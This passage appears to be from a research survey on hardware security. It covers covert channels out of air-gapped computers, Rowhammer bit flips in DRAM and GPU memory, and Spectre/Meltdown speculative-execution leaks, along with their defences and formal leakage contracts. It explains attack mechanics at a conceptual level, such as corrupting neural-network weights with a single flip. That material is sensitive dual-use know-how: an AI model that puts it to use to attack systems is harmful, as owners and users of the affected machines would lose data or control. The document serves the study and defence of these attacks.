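Until recently, the owner of a large database could reasonably ignore these channels, but *TrojPix* makes that harder to justify. Stealing a few gigabytes would take only hours, though a terabyte would still take a month and a half, with an antenna about ten metres away and the computer's screen connection active throughout.

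### The sender and the listener

The operations that produce deliberate signals are mostly permitted. Any program allowed to read files can make a hard drive seek, and any program allowed to run can heat the processor, though setting a fan's speed usually requires a suitable driver. Each layer also keeps working correctly, since the drive returns the right data, no file changes, and the processor stays within its normal temperature limits.

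The activity that produces these signals looks unusual on close inspection. Guri and colleagues found that most programs read files in sequence and rarely move the drive's arm between tracks, so their noise comes in short bursts. A drive that seeks back and forth for minutes is unusual. In the heat experiments, half an hour of writing, browsing and watching videos left the temperature inside the case unchanged, while sustained heavy work raised it. A monitor watching a single layer could therefore flag this activity, though it might also raise false alarms when somebody compiled a large program or searched a full disk.

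*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes software that signals by changing how a computer manages its USB devices, for example by making a connected phone start and stop charging. The software needs administrator rights and sends only 0.2 to 1 bit per second. Security products commonly inspect the data that passes over the USB connection, but the stolen data never appears there. The changes of power or device state can appear in the computer's logs, and Choi and colleagues recommend that defenders treat those events as relevant to security.

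The harm itself is harder to find, because it consists in the phone recovering the key from the ticking, and neither a log of the computer nor a description of the room would include that. A complete log could show that the drive's arm moved in a pattern set by the key, but the log would be the same if the room were empty and nobody received the key. A description of the room would include a ticking computer and a phone on a desk, which are found in most offices.

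This inexpressibility applies only to the transmission. An attacker must first install malicious software on an isolated computer, and in most of the experiments on a phone or watch as well, which probably breaks a rule at some layer. The studies mostly assume this step has succeeded, so they show what an attacker could do after a break-in but provide little evidence about how likely the break-in is.

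### Use outside laboratories

*Talking to the Airgap* reports that capable attackers have entered isolated systems through tampered hardware, compromised suppliers and portable media. Its best-known example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. These cases show that the main precondition, a break-in, is realistic, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried data out by sound, heat or radio.

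The evidence that attackers have used these methods in the field is much weaker. Guri and colleagues mention one report. In 2013, security researchers claimed to have found malware, nicknamed BadBIOS, that used ultrasound to communicate between air-gapped laptops. Guri and colleagues present this as a claim and don't say that anyone confirmed it.

The United States and NATO have standards, known as Tempest, that limit how far equipment may radiate signals that an eavesdropper could learn from. According to Guri and colleagues, these standards remained highly classified throughout the Cold War, and the more informative documents on defence still are. Governments evidently considered passive listening a serious enough threat to pay for protection, but we can't tell from the standards how often anyone listened.

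A lack of confirmed cases would be hard to interpret. These channels leave no trace in network logs, and an intelligence service that used one would have good reason to keep it secret. But the channels may also be rarely used, since an attacker who can get a USB stick into a building may be able to get it out again with the data on it. That is faster than most of these channels and doesn't require a second infected device.

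## How Rowhammer turns memory reads into changed data

Rowhammer is a fault attack in which a program reads its own memory so often that data changes in memory it isn't allowed to access. Signals sent by sound, heat or radio, by contrast, carry data out of a computer without altering the data.

A memory chip opens a row of cells by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it, called the wordline, and closes the row by lowering the voltage. The rows are so close together that each rise and fall slightly disturbs the charge in cells in neighboring rows. Normally this does no damage, because the chip regularly rewrites every cell, a process called a refresh, which restores the lost charge. But if the chip opens and closes one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip reads its 1 as a 0, an error called a bit flip. The next refresh then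 writes the wrong value back at full strength.

Software assumes that a line such as x := y changes nothing but x, and a bit flip breaks that assumption. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) give two rules that memory should follow: a read should change nothing at any address, and a write should change only the address it is meant for. Opening a row repeatedly can break both rules. All the errors they found were in rows other than the one the program was using. Different rows hold different blocks of the software's memory, so a program that accesses only its own blocks can corrupt blocks that belong to other software.

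### What happens between the rows

Kim and colleagues could not examine the inside of the chips, so they could only suggest causes. One was that a changing voltage on one wordline disturbs the voltage on the next, which partly opens the neighboring row for a moment and lets charge escape.

*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) gives a more detailed account. Flaws in the silicon near a wordline trap electrons while the wordline's voltage is high and release them when it falls. Some of these electrons drift into a cell in the next row and turn a 1 into a 0. In modern chips, however, a wordline is close to only half the cells in the next row. In the other half, the high voltage draws electrons out of the cells, and some never return, which can turn a 0 into a 1.

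The study compared this theory with commercial memory chips, working out which kind of neighbour each bit had. In every module but one, all the flips went in the predicted direction, and in the exception 99.7 per cent did. Earlier models did worse when the rows on both sides of a cell were active. They predicted that flips from 0 to 1 would be suppressed, but real chips flip bits in both directions, and the study's new simulations reproduce this.

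Keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbours. This effect, called RowPress, needs far fewer openings than Rowhammer does. *JENGA* (2026) mentions a third effect, ColumnDisturb, and explains that these effects are getting worse because smaller cells hold less charge, so it takes less interference to change what they store.

### From a fault to an attack

The industry knew about the problem by 2012, when Intel filed patent applications on it. Kim and colleagues showed how common it was by testing 129 memory modules, the small boards of chips that plug into a computer, from three major manufacturers. They produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Opening one row as few as 139,000 times could cause an error, and in the worst case one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

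These chips can open the same row about once every 50 nanoseconds, so 139,000 openings take about 7 milliseconds. The standard for this type of memory requires each row to be refreshed only once every 64 milliseconds, about nine times as long as the attack needs.

Kim and colleagues also produced errors on ordinary computers, using a program with no special privileges. On three Intel processors, it flipped between about 8,000 and 11,500 bits in a two-gigabyte module, depending on the processor and the data stored beforehand. On an AMD processor that accessed memory about half as fast, it flipped 47 bits in one test and 12 in another. Reading repeatedly from a row that stayed open caused no errors, which is evidence that repeatedly opening and closing the row causes them.

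Rowhammer's bit flips are useful to an attacker because they are repeatable. Mutlu and Kim (2019) stress in their survey, *RowHammer*, that a cell that has failed once is very likely to fail again under the same treatment. On the blog of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed that such errors could give an ordinary program full control of a machine.

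Rowhammer attacks defeated, among other safeguards, a Google system that checked a program's instructions before running them. The system relied on the instructions staying the same after the check, as they should if nothing writes to them. A similar flaw lets a user change what a file name refers to between a permission check and the opening of the file, but someone has to issue a command to make that change, and the file system can record it. Rowhammer changes the instructions without any program writing to them.

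### Refreshing, correcting and counting

The simplest defence is to refresh memory more often, which gives the disturbance less time to build up. Some computer makers doubled the rate, but at 50 nanoseconds per opening, a row can still open 640,000 times in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes. To stay below 139,000 openings, the system would have to refresh every row about nine times as often as the standard requires. Refreshing uses energy and makes programs wait for memory.

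Kim and colleagues proposed refreshing rows at random instead. Each time a row opens and closes, the memory system refreshes a given neighbour with a small probability p. It doesn't need to record which rows are busy, because a row that opens very often will almost certainly trigger a refresh of its neighbours in time. The chance that a given neighbour goes without a refresh for N openings is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than one in 10⁶⁰ for p = 0.001 and N = 139,000. According to Mutlu and Kim, the method slows a computer by less than 0.75 per cent.

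The number of openings needed for a flip has since fallen sharply. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 (the generation Kim and colleagues tested), 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power version of DDR4. At 4,800 openings and the same p, the chance that a neighbour gets no refresh rises to about 1 in 120. Raising p to 0.005 reduces that chance to about 1 in 28 billion but requires five times as many extra refreshes.

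From DDR4 onwards, chips have had a built-in defence called target row refresh. A circuit in the chip looks for rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the circuit can track only a limited number of rows and that researchers found ways to overwhelm it. Blacksmith, an attack on DDR4, flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte.

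Manufacturers improved the circuit for the next generation, DDR5. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found considerably fewer blind spots in the new circuit but could still defeat it. They disclosed the attack in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that it worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest maker of such memory, and gained full control of a computer in less than two minutes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls this the first such takeover of a standard desktop machine with DDR5.

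DDR5 chips also contain error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the chip detect and often repair wrong values. The Phoenix researchers at ETH Zürich said they had proved that ECC inside the chip "does not stop RowHammer" (quoted in The Hacker News, *RowHammer Attack*, 2025). Researchers had already broken the stronger ECC in the two previous generations of server memory.

A more thorough defence is per-row activation counting, which the industry's standards body added to the DDR5 specification in April 2024. The chip keeps a counter for every row, and when a count gets too high, it signals the memory controller to pause normal traffic while it refreshes the rows at risk. Counting every row means that no busy row is missed, which avoids the main weakness of target row refresh. An older scheme, refresh management, sets aside time for such refreshes without counting each row. Both schemes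 are optional in DDR5, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar knew of no commercial system that used either in 2025.

### Graphics memory

Until 2025, nobody had shown Rowhammer working on the separate memory of a graphics card. Graphics processors, or GPUs, run most neural networks, and they are harder to attack this way than ordinary processors. Their memory responds about four times more slowly and refreshes more often, and Nvidia, which makes most GPUs, doesn't publish how they arrange data in memory.

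In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto flipped eight bits on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They hammered only four of the card's many memory banks, or about half a gigabyte out of 48. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition networks by between 56 and 80 per cent. A neural network stores what it has learnt as a large set of numbers called weights, in this case in a 16-bit format with a five-bit exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.1 becomes roughly 6,550 and distorts every calculation that uses it.

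GPUHammer assumed the card's ECC was off, and Nvidia recommended turning it on. Many owners leave it off because it can slow the card by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the memory. Two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

Three more attacks became public in early April 2026. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use errors on the graphics card to take control of the whole computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote the GDDRHammer paper, as saying that Rowhammer "is a serious threat on GPUs as well". Both attacks require the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device can reach, to be off, as it is by default.

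The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works even with the IOMMU on. It also stole secret keys from a cryptography library while the library was using the card, and reduced the accuracy of neural networks from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Like the other two attacks, it requires ECC to be off.

GPUThor succeeded with ECC on. The Toronto group reported it to Nvidia that same month and published it in September. The table shows how many flips each attack produced on A6000 cards with ECC off.

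| Attack | Made public | Flips per gigabyte | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | Neural networks lose most of their accuracy |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | September 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the computer, ECC on |

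The number of flips matters because ECC can repair only one wrong bit in each group of data. On these cards, each group appears to be 16 bytes, with one extra byte for checking. If two bits in a group are wrong, the card detects the error but can't repair it. With three or more, it may make the wrong repair and treat the result as good data. A few scattered flips will almost never fall in the same group, but among tens of thousands some do. GPUThor reports 387 double flips and two triple ones in tests on four models of card.

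About once an hour, the A6000 had an error that ECC couldn't correct. The card then stops all its programs and needs a reset, but stopping takes about 10 milliseconds, during which a program can still use the bad data. Lin and colleagues exploited both this delay and the undetected triple flips to gain control.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that there is no patch and that, according to the researchers, only new hardware can fix the problem. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia replied that the same method had produced no flips on two other types of graphics memory, GDDR6X and HBM2e. Large AI systems mostly run on cards with HBM. This is somewhat reassuring, but DDR5 and cards with ECC had also withstood the first attacks people tried on them.

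### Why the defences keep failing

Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017), in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, looked for a pattern in these failures. They sorted the software defences of the time into five classes:

- inspecting a program's code before it runs;
- monitoring the processor's own activity counters;
- looking for suspicious patterns of memory access;
- preventing programs from filling up memory, which attackers did to steer valuable data into weak cells;
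- keeping the operating system's memory physically apart from that of other programs.

All the defences in a class share an assumption, so one attack that violates it defeats them all. The last class, for example, assumes that an attacker has to corrupt the operating system's own memory. Gruss and colleagues instead changed the instructions of a program outside the operating system's core that can grant administrator rights, so it didn't matter how well the operating system's memory was protected. Their complete attack worked with defences from all five classes in place.

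The study covered software remedies for existing computers and doesn't prove that every defence must fail. Random refreshing, for example, doesn't depend on the attacker's aims or choice of victim. It only requires reliable figures for how many openings cause a flip and how far the disturbance reaches. Gruss and colleagues also tested the idea of not using vulnerable memory, which would have ruled out more than 95 per cent of the memory on several of their machines.

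Even a defence that prevents every flip can create a covert channel. Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* that memory pauses when it protects a row, and that other programs on the same machine can detect the delay. Programs can also trigger these pauses through their memory use, so a sender can signal to a receiver by choosing whether to cause one. The channel is of the kind Lampson described, but it uses row counters instead of file locks.

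Bostancı and colleagues simulated a computer with the two defences they studied, because both are optional and not yet common. They measured each channel's capacity, the raw bit rate multiplied by 1 − H(e), where e is the share of bits that arrive wrong and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the portion lost to correcting them. If 5 per cent of the bits are wrong, for example, about 71 per cent of the raw rate remains. Per-row counting gave a channel of 38,600 bits per second, and refresh management gave one of 48,600. At either rate, a 256-bit key would take less than a hundredth of a second to send.

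The pauses are also a side channel. In a second experiment, the simulated attacker could guess with high accuracy which website a browser was loading based on the pauses the browser caused.

One remedy is to pause at a fixed rate, whatever the programs are doing, so that the pauses carry no information. Lampson suggested something similar when he proposed that an operating system make unneeded disk accesses. For memory that flips after 1,024 openings, fixed-rate pauses slow the computer by 7 per cent on average, and the slowdown grows as memory becomes more fragile. Starting the counters at random values slows the computer less, but it does not close the channel, only reducing its capacity by 86 per cent on average. For memory that flips after 64 openings, the computer ran 9.2 times faster with random starting values than with fixed-rate pauses.

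*JENGA* exploits counter-based defences in another way, to disrupt the predictable timing that real-time systems such as industrial controllers depend on. If a defence stops the machine when it detects an error, an attacker can stop the machine by causing one. Gruss and colleagues warned that an attacker could shut down many cloud computers at once by causing errors in a protected area of memory, because the processor halts when it finds one. On Nvidia's cards, each error that ECC can't repair also uses up a spare row, and after 512 such errors, or nine in the same bank of memory, the card reports itself as defective.

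### Reasons to doubt the threat

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that Rowhammer threatens a carefully built system. The sceptic would argue that the attack succeeds only if many conditions hold at once. The attacker must know the target's exact hardware and software, including what to corrupt and where in memory it is. The target must run the attacker's code and leave it undisturbed for minutes or even days. It must have no backup computers to compare results with and no quick correction of memory errors. It must also not crash, although flipping bits more or less blindly usually crashes a machine. On this view, most new papers repeat an old attack on hardware with newer defences, while real attackers rely on simpler tricks such as infected USB sticks.

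Attackers need detailed knowledge of the hardware, but they can take their time acquiring it when the hardware is mass-produced. The Toronto group worked out the A6000's unpublished memory layout on a card that anybody can buy. Weak cells keep failing in the same places, so an attacker can also find them before attempting anything else. The need for this knowledge gives much better protection to a custom-built system that outsiders can't get hold of.

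Of the attack's requirements, the need to run code on the target has been the hardest to avoid. Nearly all these attacks fail against a device that runs only a fixed program from read-only memory. Mutlu and Kim's survey lists one exception, in which an attacker takes over a remote computer through a network protocol that gives one machine direct access to another's memory. But many computers are meant to run other people's code. The same survey lists attacks in which an app without any permissions takes over a phone, and in which one virtual machine takes over another on the same computer. Browsers run code from the sites they visit, and AI agents that execute code meet this requirement by design.

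On some machines, Rowhammer takes less time than the sceptic suggests. The DDR5 attack took less than two minutes, and code on a rented server or in a phone app can run for far longer than that. But defences can slow an attack enough for time to matter. With ECC on, GPUThor took about an hour on average to cause each error that the card couldn't repair.

The results on DDR5 and GPUThor show that a few extra bits per group of data do not provide enough redundancy. These results don't apply to systems in which three separate computers vote on every result, because an attacker would have to cause the same error in at least two of them at the same time, and none of these papers attempts that.

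Crashes are a risk for an attacker who wants control, because an A6000 that needs a reset every hour would attract its owner's attention, though the owner might only suspect a faulty card. For an attacker who only wants to disable the machine, the crash is the goal. According to GPUThor, recovery from each crash can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud.

The conditions therefore protect satellites and safety controllers well, but shared servers, phones and personal computers much less. The sceptic is also right that much of this research repeats earlier attacks against newer defences. But manufacturers had told customers to rely on each of those defences, so it is useful to know that they failed.

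The record of real attacks supports the sceptic more strongly. Researchers carried out every takeover described here, on equipment they owned or rented. Seaborn and Dullien knew of no app in Google's Chrome Web Store that had used their method. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a reward of only 600 dollars for a flaw that gives control of a whole machine, which suggests that the company didn't consider it urgent. Some attacks may have been mistaken for ordinary memory faults, but the sceptic's argument that criminals have easier ways in is enough to explain the lack of known cases.

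### In what sense the reads are harmless

Every read in a Rowhammer attack is permitted, because the program reads only its own memory. Each read is also ordinary on its own, but the rate of reads is unusual. The processor's cache normally handles repeated reads of the same data, so a program rarely makes the memory chip open one row tens of thousands of times between refreshes. Gruss and colleagues describe such traffic as abnormal, and an observer who saw only the commands to the chip could notice it without knowing its purpose.

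The damage is also easy to describe in the memory layer's own terms. A bit changed although nothing wrote to it, so the layer now holds the wrong data. By Reineke's definition, a processor that leaks a secret through its timing is still correct, but a machine with a flipped bit is not. Calling Rowhammer harmless at every layer is therefore too strong.

ECC is a single-layer monitor that checks stored bits against other stored bits, without any information about the programs that use them. It still detects every double flip, and GPUThor reports only two triple flips compared with 387 double flips.

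But the memory layer can't explain the whole attack. Nothing at that layer shows that the flipped bit belonged to a table of permissions, or that a stranger now controls the machine. Software can't see the cause either, because the addresses it uses don't show which rows lie side by side. Similarly, in SQL injection, the database can record the loss of a table without any sign of how the command got in. After an attack like GPUHammer, the software that runs a neural network has even less evidence. A weight of 6,550 is a valid number in its format, and the software can detect only that the network has started to give wrong answers.

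## Speculative execution and the limits of a hardware specification

Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, extract secrets from work that a processor does in advance and then discards. Unlike a successful Rowhammer attack, which corrupts a value in memory, they leave every register and every byte of memory as the instruction set requires.

### How discarded work leaves a trace

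Programs constantly reach branches, where the next instruction depends on some condition. If the condition involves a value in main memory, the processor may need several hundred clock cycles to find out which way to go. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin et al., 2018) explains how processors avoid this wait through speculative execution. The processor saves a copy of its registers, predicts the outcome from what happened at earlier branches, and continues along the predicted path. It keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, having lost about as much time as it would have by waiting.

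Suppose a program holds a list of ten prices and checks that any position a user asks for is between 1 and 10. After many valid requests, somebody asks for position 5,000. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, as it always has, and reads whatever is stored 5,000 places along. Say this is one character of a password, stored as the number 71. If the program uses each price to look up an entry in a second table, the processor also fetches entry 71 of that table. Then the check fails, the processor restores its registers, and the program refuses the request, as its author intended.

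However, entry 71 is still in the cache. Anyone who can time reads from the second table will see that this entry loads faster than the others, which reveals the character. The processor undoes changes to registers and memory because the instruction set defines what those must contain, but it need not undo changes to the cache, whose contents the instruction set doesn't define. According to Kocher and colleagues, people had assumed that wrong predictions had no consequences for security because processors reversed their results.

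Timing attacks were more than twenty years old by then, but they could only observe calculations that a program actually carried out. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) points out that this limit had made them mostly a problem for encryption software, which developers could harden specially. In the example above, the program never uses the password, which only has to be somewhere in the same memory.

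### What Spectre and Meltdown could read

Kocher and colleagues used Spectre to read the entire memory of another program, which they had written as a test victim. They also wrote a JavaScript program that read data belonging to the browser running it. Any website can send such a program to a visitor. The attacks worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm.

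The list of prices illustrates Spectre variant 1. Variant 2 exploits jumps whose destinations a program computes as it runs. The processor records where recent jumps went, but to save space it indexes them by a shortened address, so a jump in the attacker's program can determine the prediction for a jump in the victim's. The victim then briefly executes a piece of its own code that the attacker chose.

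Meltdown breaks the isolation between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. For speed, operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space (the set of addresses the program can refer to) and mark it as off limits. If a program tried to read that memory, the processor blocked the attempt. But the affected processors did so only after later instructions had already used the forbidden value and left a trace in the cache.

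In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read kernel memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second, on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. On Linux and OS X, the kernel's share of the address space included all the machine's physical memory, and so every other program's data. Copying 16 gigabytes at that rate would take about nine hours. Lipp and colleagues write that "no security problem arises" at the level of the instruction set, because the processor discards the forbidden value before the program can use it.

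A good remedy for Meltdown already existed. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that a patch called KAISER essentially removes the kernel from each program's address space, so Meltdown has nothing to read. KAISER's developers had wanted to hide the kernel's location in memory from attackers. Linux, Windows and OS X all adopted versions of the patch, and no application had to change.

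Spectre has no equivalent remedy, because the victim reads only memory it is allowed to read, and nobody can remove a program's own data from its address space. The processor also cannot enforce the limit of ten prices, because that limit is specific to one program and, unlike the mark on kernel memory, is not part of the hardware.

The Meltdown patch closed only one route to kernel data. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi et al., 2019) showed that an ordinary program could recover the kernel's recently written data from the store buffer, a processor component that nobody had explored for this purpose.

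### Why software alone could not repair the damage

McIlroy and colleagues, engineers at Google, tried to protect V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They concluded that there was no comprehensive software remedy on the processors of the time.

Part of the argument is mathematical. The cache can hold many different contents while the registers and memory stay the same, and some of these contents make the processor faster than others. A program can therefore put the processor into a fast or a slow state to record a 1 or a 0, erase every sign of the bit from the registers and memory, and recover it later by timing the processor. This works on any machine with hidden state that affects its speed. Making the clock less precise doesn't help much, because a program can repeat an operation until even a tiny difference becomes measurable.

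This proves that a channel exists, but the channel does no harm until a secret gets into it, and speculative execution can put one there. McIlroy and colleagues found that in most programming languages with access to a clock, an attacker could write a procedure that obeys the language's rules and still reads any bit in the memory of its process, the running program it belongs to. They leaked more than a kilobyte per second with a C++ program, and more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse clock.

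They then measured how much various defences slowed a standard JavaScript benchmark. Blocking speculation at every branch slowed it by a factor of 2.8, and protecting the jumps that variant 2 exploits slowed it by a factor of 1.52. Masking adds arithmetic that turns any out-of-range position into zero, even on a wrongly predicted path. This slowed the benchmark by 10 per cent when applied only to lists and by 19 per cent when extended to other kinds of check.

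Masking changes nothing in normal execution, because the program's own check has already rejected bad positions, so a compiler can treat it as redundant. One of V8's engineers added an optimisation that unintentionally removed some of the protection.

Another version of Spectre, variant 4, was worse. To save time, a processor may predict that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write that is still in progress. If the prediction is wrong, the processor briefly works with a value that the program has already overwritten, then discards the work. During that time, any variable might hold old data of the wrong type, and programmers can't write sensible checks for that. "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of," the engineers wrote. Chrome now puts different websites in separate processes instead, so that a malicious page's address space contains no other site's data.

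The engineers had good reason to want a software remedy, so their failure to find one is fairly persuasive evidence that none exists. But they reported only that none was known in 2019, and no theorem rules one out. In fact, they proved that masking works against variant 1 in their simplified model of a processor. Their conclusion also applies only to secrets within one address space. Separate processes restore much of the lost protection, provided that the processor isolates them from one another.

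### Attacks and fixes in 2025 and 2026

Newer processors tag each prediction with the privilege level it belongs to, as a defence against Spectre variant 2. Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)* describes a 2025 attack that defeats these tags by exploiting race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events inside the predictor.

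In August 2026, AMD warned of an attack developed by Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT. When a function inside the Linux kernel finishes, the processor predicts where execution will return to. As a defence, Linux clears the predictor just before the return. The attack interrupts the processor in the two-instruction gap between the clearing and the return, so that the predictor picks up new content. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026), an ordinary program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92 per cent accuracy. In five of ten trials, it found and read the file of scrambled passwords, which took 18 minutes on average.

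The researchers carried out the full attack on one AMD generation, Zen 2, but AMD lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. Linux has a patch. Intel's processors have a related weakness, but *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that Intel preferred to pay the researchers a bounty.

A second attack, which the Dutch research group VUSec disclosed in September, exploits software that generates machine code as it runs, as browsers do for JavaScript. Such software often puts new code where old code was. The processor executes the new instructions, as the instruction set requires, but it may keep predictions it made for the old ones and so jump speculatively into the middle of the new code. The group's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) demonstrates this against the Linux kernel on recent Intel processors, despite the enabled defences. The attack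 leaks only 8 bytes per second, which was enough to find and copy the scrambled administrator password. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that the problem affects all three companies' designs.

VUSec also looked at GraalVM, an Oracle product that runs untrusted code and masks every memory access the code makes. A leftover prediction can make the processor skip the masking before an access. McIlroy and colleagues had warned that variant 2 could defeat masking in this way. In VUSec's experiments, GraalVM's own activity erased the predictions before an attacker could use them, but the group doubts that it always will.

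The processor makers replied that their chips already have a command for clearing predictions and that software should use it. Oracle and the Linux developers have deployed fixes. Linux now clears the predictions on all cores when certain generated programs reuse memory that held earlier programs, and it tries to avoid such reuse. This should have little effect on performance, because Linux does the clearing only in those cases.

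The overhead of broader defences has fallen too. Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a compiler for Arm processors that protects programs against several of these attacks and slows a standard set of benchmarks by 3.85 per cent on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the V8 figures, which come from a different kind of program.

New processor families have the same weakness. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that all the major Spectre variants work on commercial processors with RISC-V, an open instruction set independent of Intel's and Arm's. On one processor, researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that in November, Google Cloud told customers with virtual machines on AMD's Turin processors to install patches and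 restart because of three further side-channel flaws.

### Contracts that cover leaks

*SpecIBT* (2026) attributes the failure of many defences to programming mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and vague or overly optimistic assumptions about the attacker. Vague assumptions are hard to avoid when no document specifies what a processor may reveal. In 2018, Kocher and colleagues were already calling for instruction sets to include this information.

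Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, worked out what such a specification could look like. Take a program p and some initial contents s of the registers and memory. Let C(p, s) be the list of everything the contract allows to leak while p runs, and let H(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p and any two initial contents s and t:

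C(p, s) = C(p, t) implies H(p, s) = H(p, t).

If two runs start with the caches and predictors in the same state and produce the same permitted leaks, the attacker can't tell them apart.

Reineke illustrates the definition with a simple processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Its attacker can see when each instruction finishes. A contract that allows every division to leak its divisor holds for this processor. A stricter contract would also hold, since the attacker learns only whether the divisor is one of those two values. A contract that allows only the number being divided to leak does not hold, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 have the same permitted leaks, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

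Programmers can then check their software against the contract without studying the processor. They have to show that changing a secret never changes the list C. This is a form of noninterference. Under the contract that leaks divisors, a program can divide a secret by 7 but not 7 by a secret. If a program passes the check and the processor satisfies the contract, two runs that differ only in the secret have the same C and therefore the same H, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret.

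Guarnieri and colleagues define several contracts for processors that speculate. The table shows three of them and the kinds of processor that satisfy each one in their models.

| What may leak | Processors that satisfy it | What programmers must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| The path through the program and the addresses it accesses | Simple ones without speculation | Secrets never affect the path or the addresses |
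| The same, including on wrongly predicted paths | Ones that speculate, even without special defences | Secrets don't affect wrongly predicted paths either |
| The path, the addresses and every value the program loads, but only in normal execution | Ones with proposed hardware defences against Spectre | The program never loads a secret in normal execution |

The list of ten prices shows why ordinary modern processors violate the contract in the top row. Suppose two memories differ only at position 5,000. In normal execution the program refuses the request in both cases, so the permitted leaks are identical, but the wrongly predicted lookup leaves the cache in different states. The contract in the middle row includes that lookup among the permitted leaks, so the processor satisfies it, and the programmer is responsible for keeping secrets away from position 5,000.

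The contract in the bottom row lets everything the program loads leak, but it still protects data that only discarded work touches. A browser needs that protection to confine an untrusted script, whose accesses then need only the usual range checks. Encryption software benefits much less because it has to load its secret key to use it. Guarnieri and colleagues found that the hardware defences they studied suit browsers but still leave extra work for programmers writing encryption software, a difference that would be easy to miss without the contracts.

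### Testing processors against contracts

Intel, AMD and Arm don't publish their designs in enough detail for outsiders to prove that a commercial processor satisfies a contract, but researchers can still test for violations. They generate programs with pairs of inputs that the contract treats as indistinguishable, run them, and look for differences in the cache. Any difference they can reproduce is a violation.

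*Revizor* (2021) applied this method to Intel processors and found Spectre, two other known types of attack and some new variants, without false alarms. Reineke reports that later versions found several unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. A similar tool found a speculative leak even in Arm's simple Cortex-A53. These tests can reveal violations but can't rule them out, since no one can try every program.

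Proofs exist for small processors with open designs. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024), for example, covers a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. Reineke says the methods don't yet work on complex commercial processors.

Arm and Intel now guarantee that, if software switches on a special mode, certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on. But the guarantees still allow timing to vary because of speculation, so they don't rule out Spectre. Reineke considers it an open problem even to express them exactly as contracts.

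A contract also protects only against the attacker it describes. Guarnieri and colleagues consider one who can observe caches, predictors and part of the queue of unfinished instructions. Protecting against an attacker who measures temperature or radio emissions would require a separate contract. Researchers have written one for power consumption and proved that a small processor called Ibex satisfies it.

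### In what sense the steps are harmless

In a Spectre attack, the steps are permitted. A user may ask for position 5,000, the program correctly refuses, and anyone may time reads of memory they have access to. Meltdown, however, depends on trying to read kernel memory, which is forbidden. It resembles the program that tries to open somebody else's file and gets an error, except that the error comes too late to prevent the leak.

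The steps are less ordinary when repeated many times. Few users ask for thousands of positions that don't exist, and few programs repeatedly time their own memory reads. A monitor could detect either pattern without knowing the attacker's goal.

Each layer stays intact, since no data changes and the processor meets Reineke's definition of correctness throughout. The harm also can't be described in terms of the instruction set, which includes neither the cache nor clock cycles.

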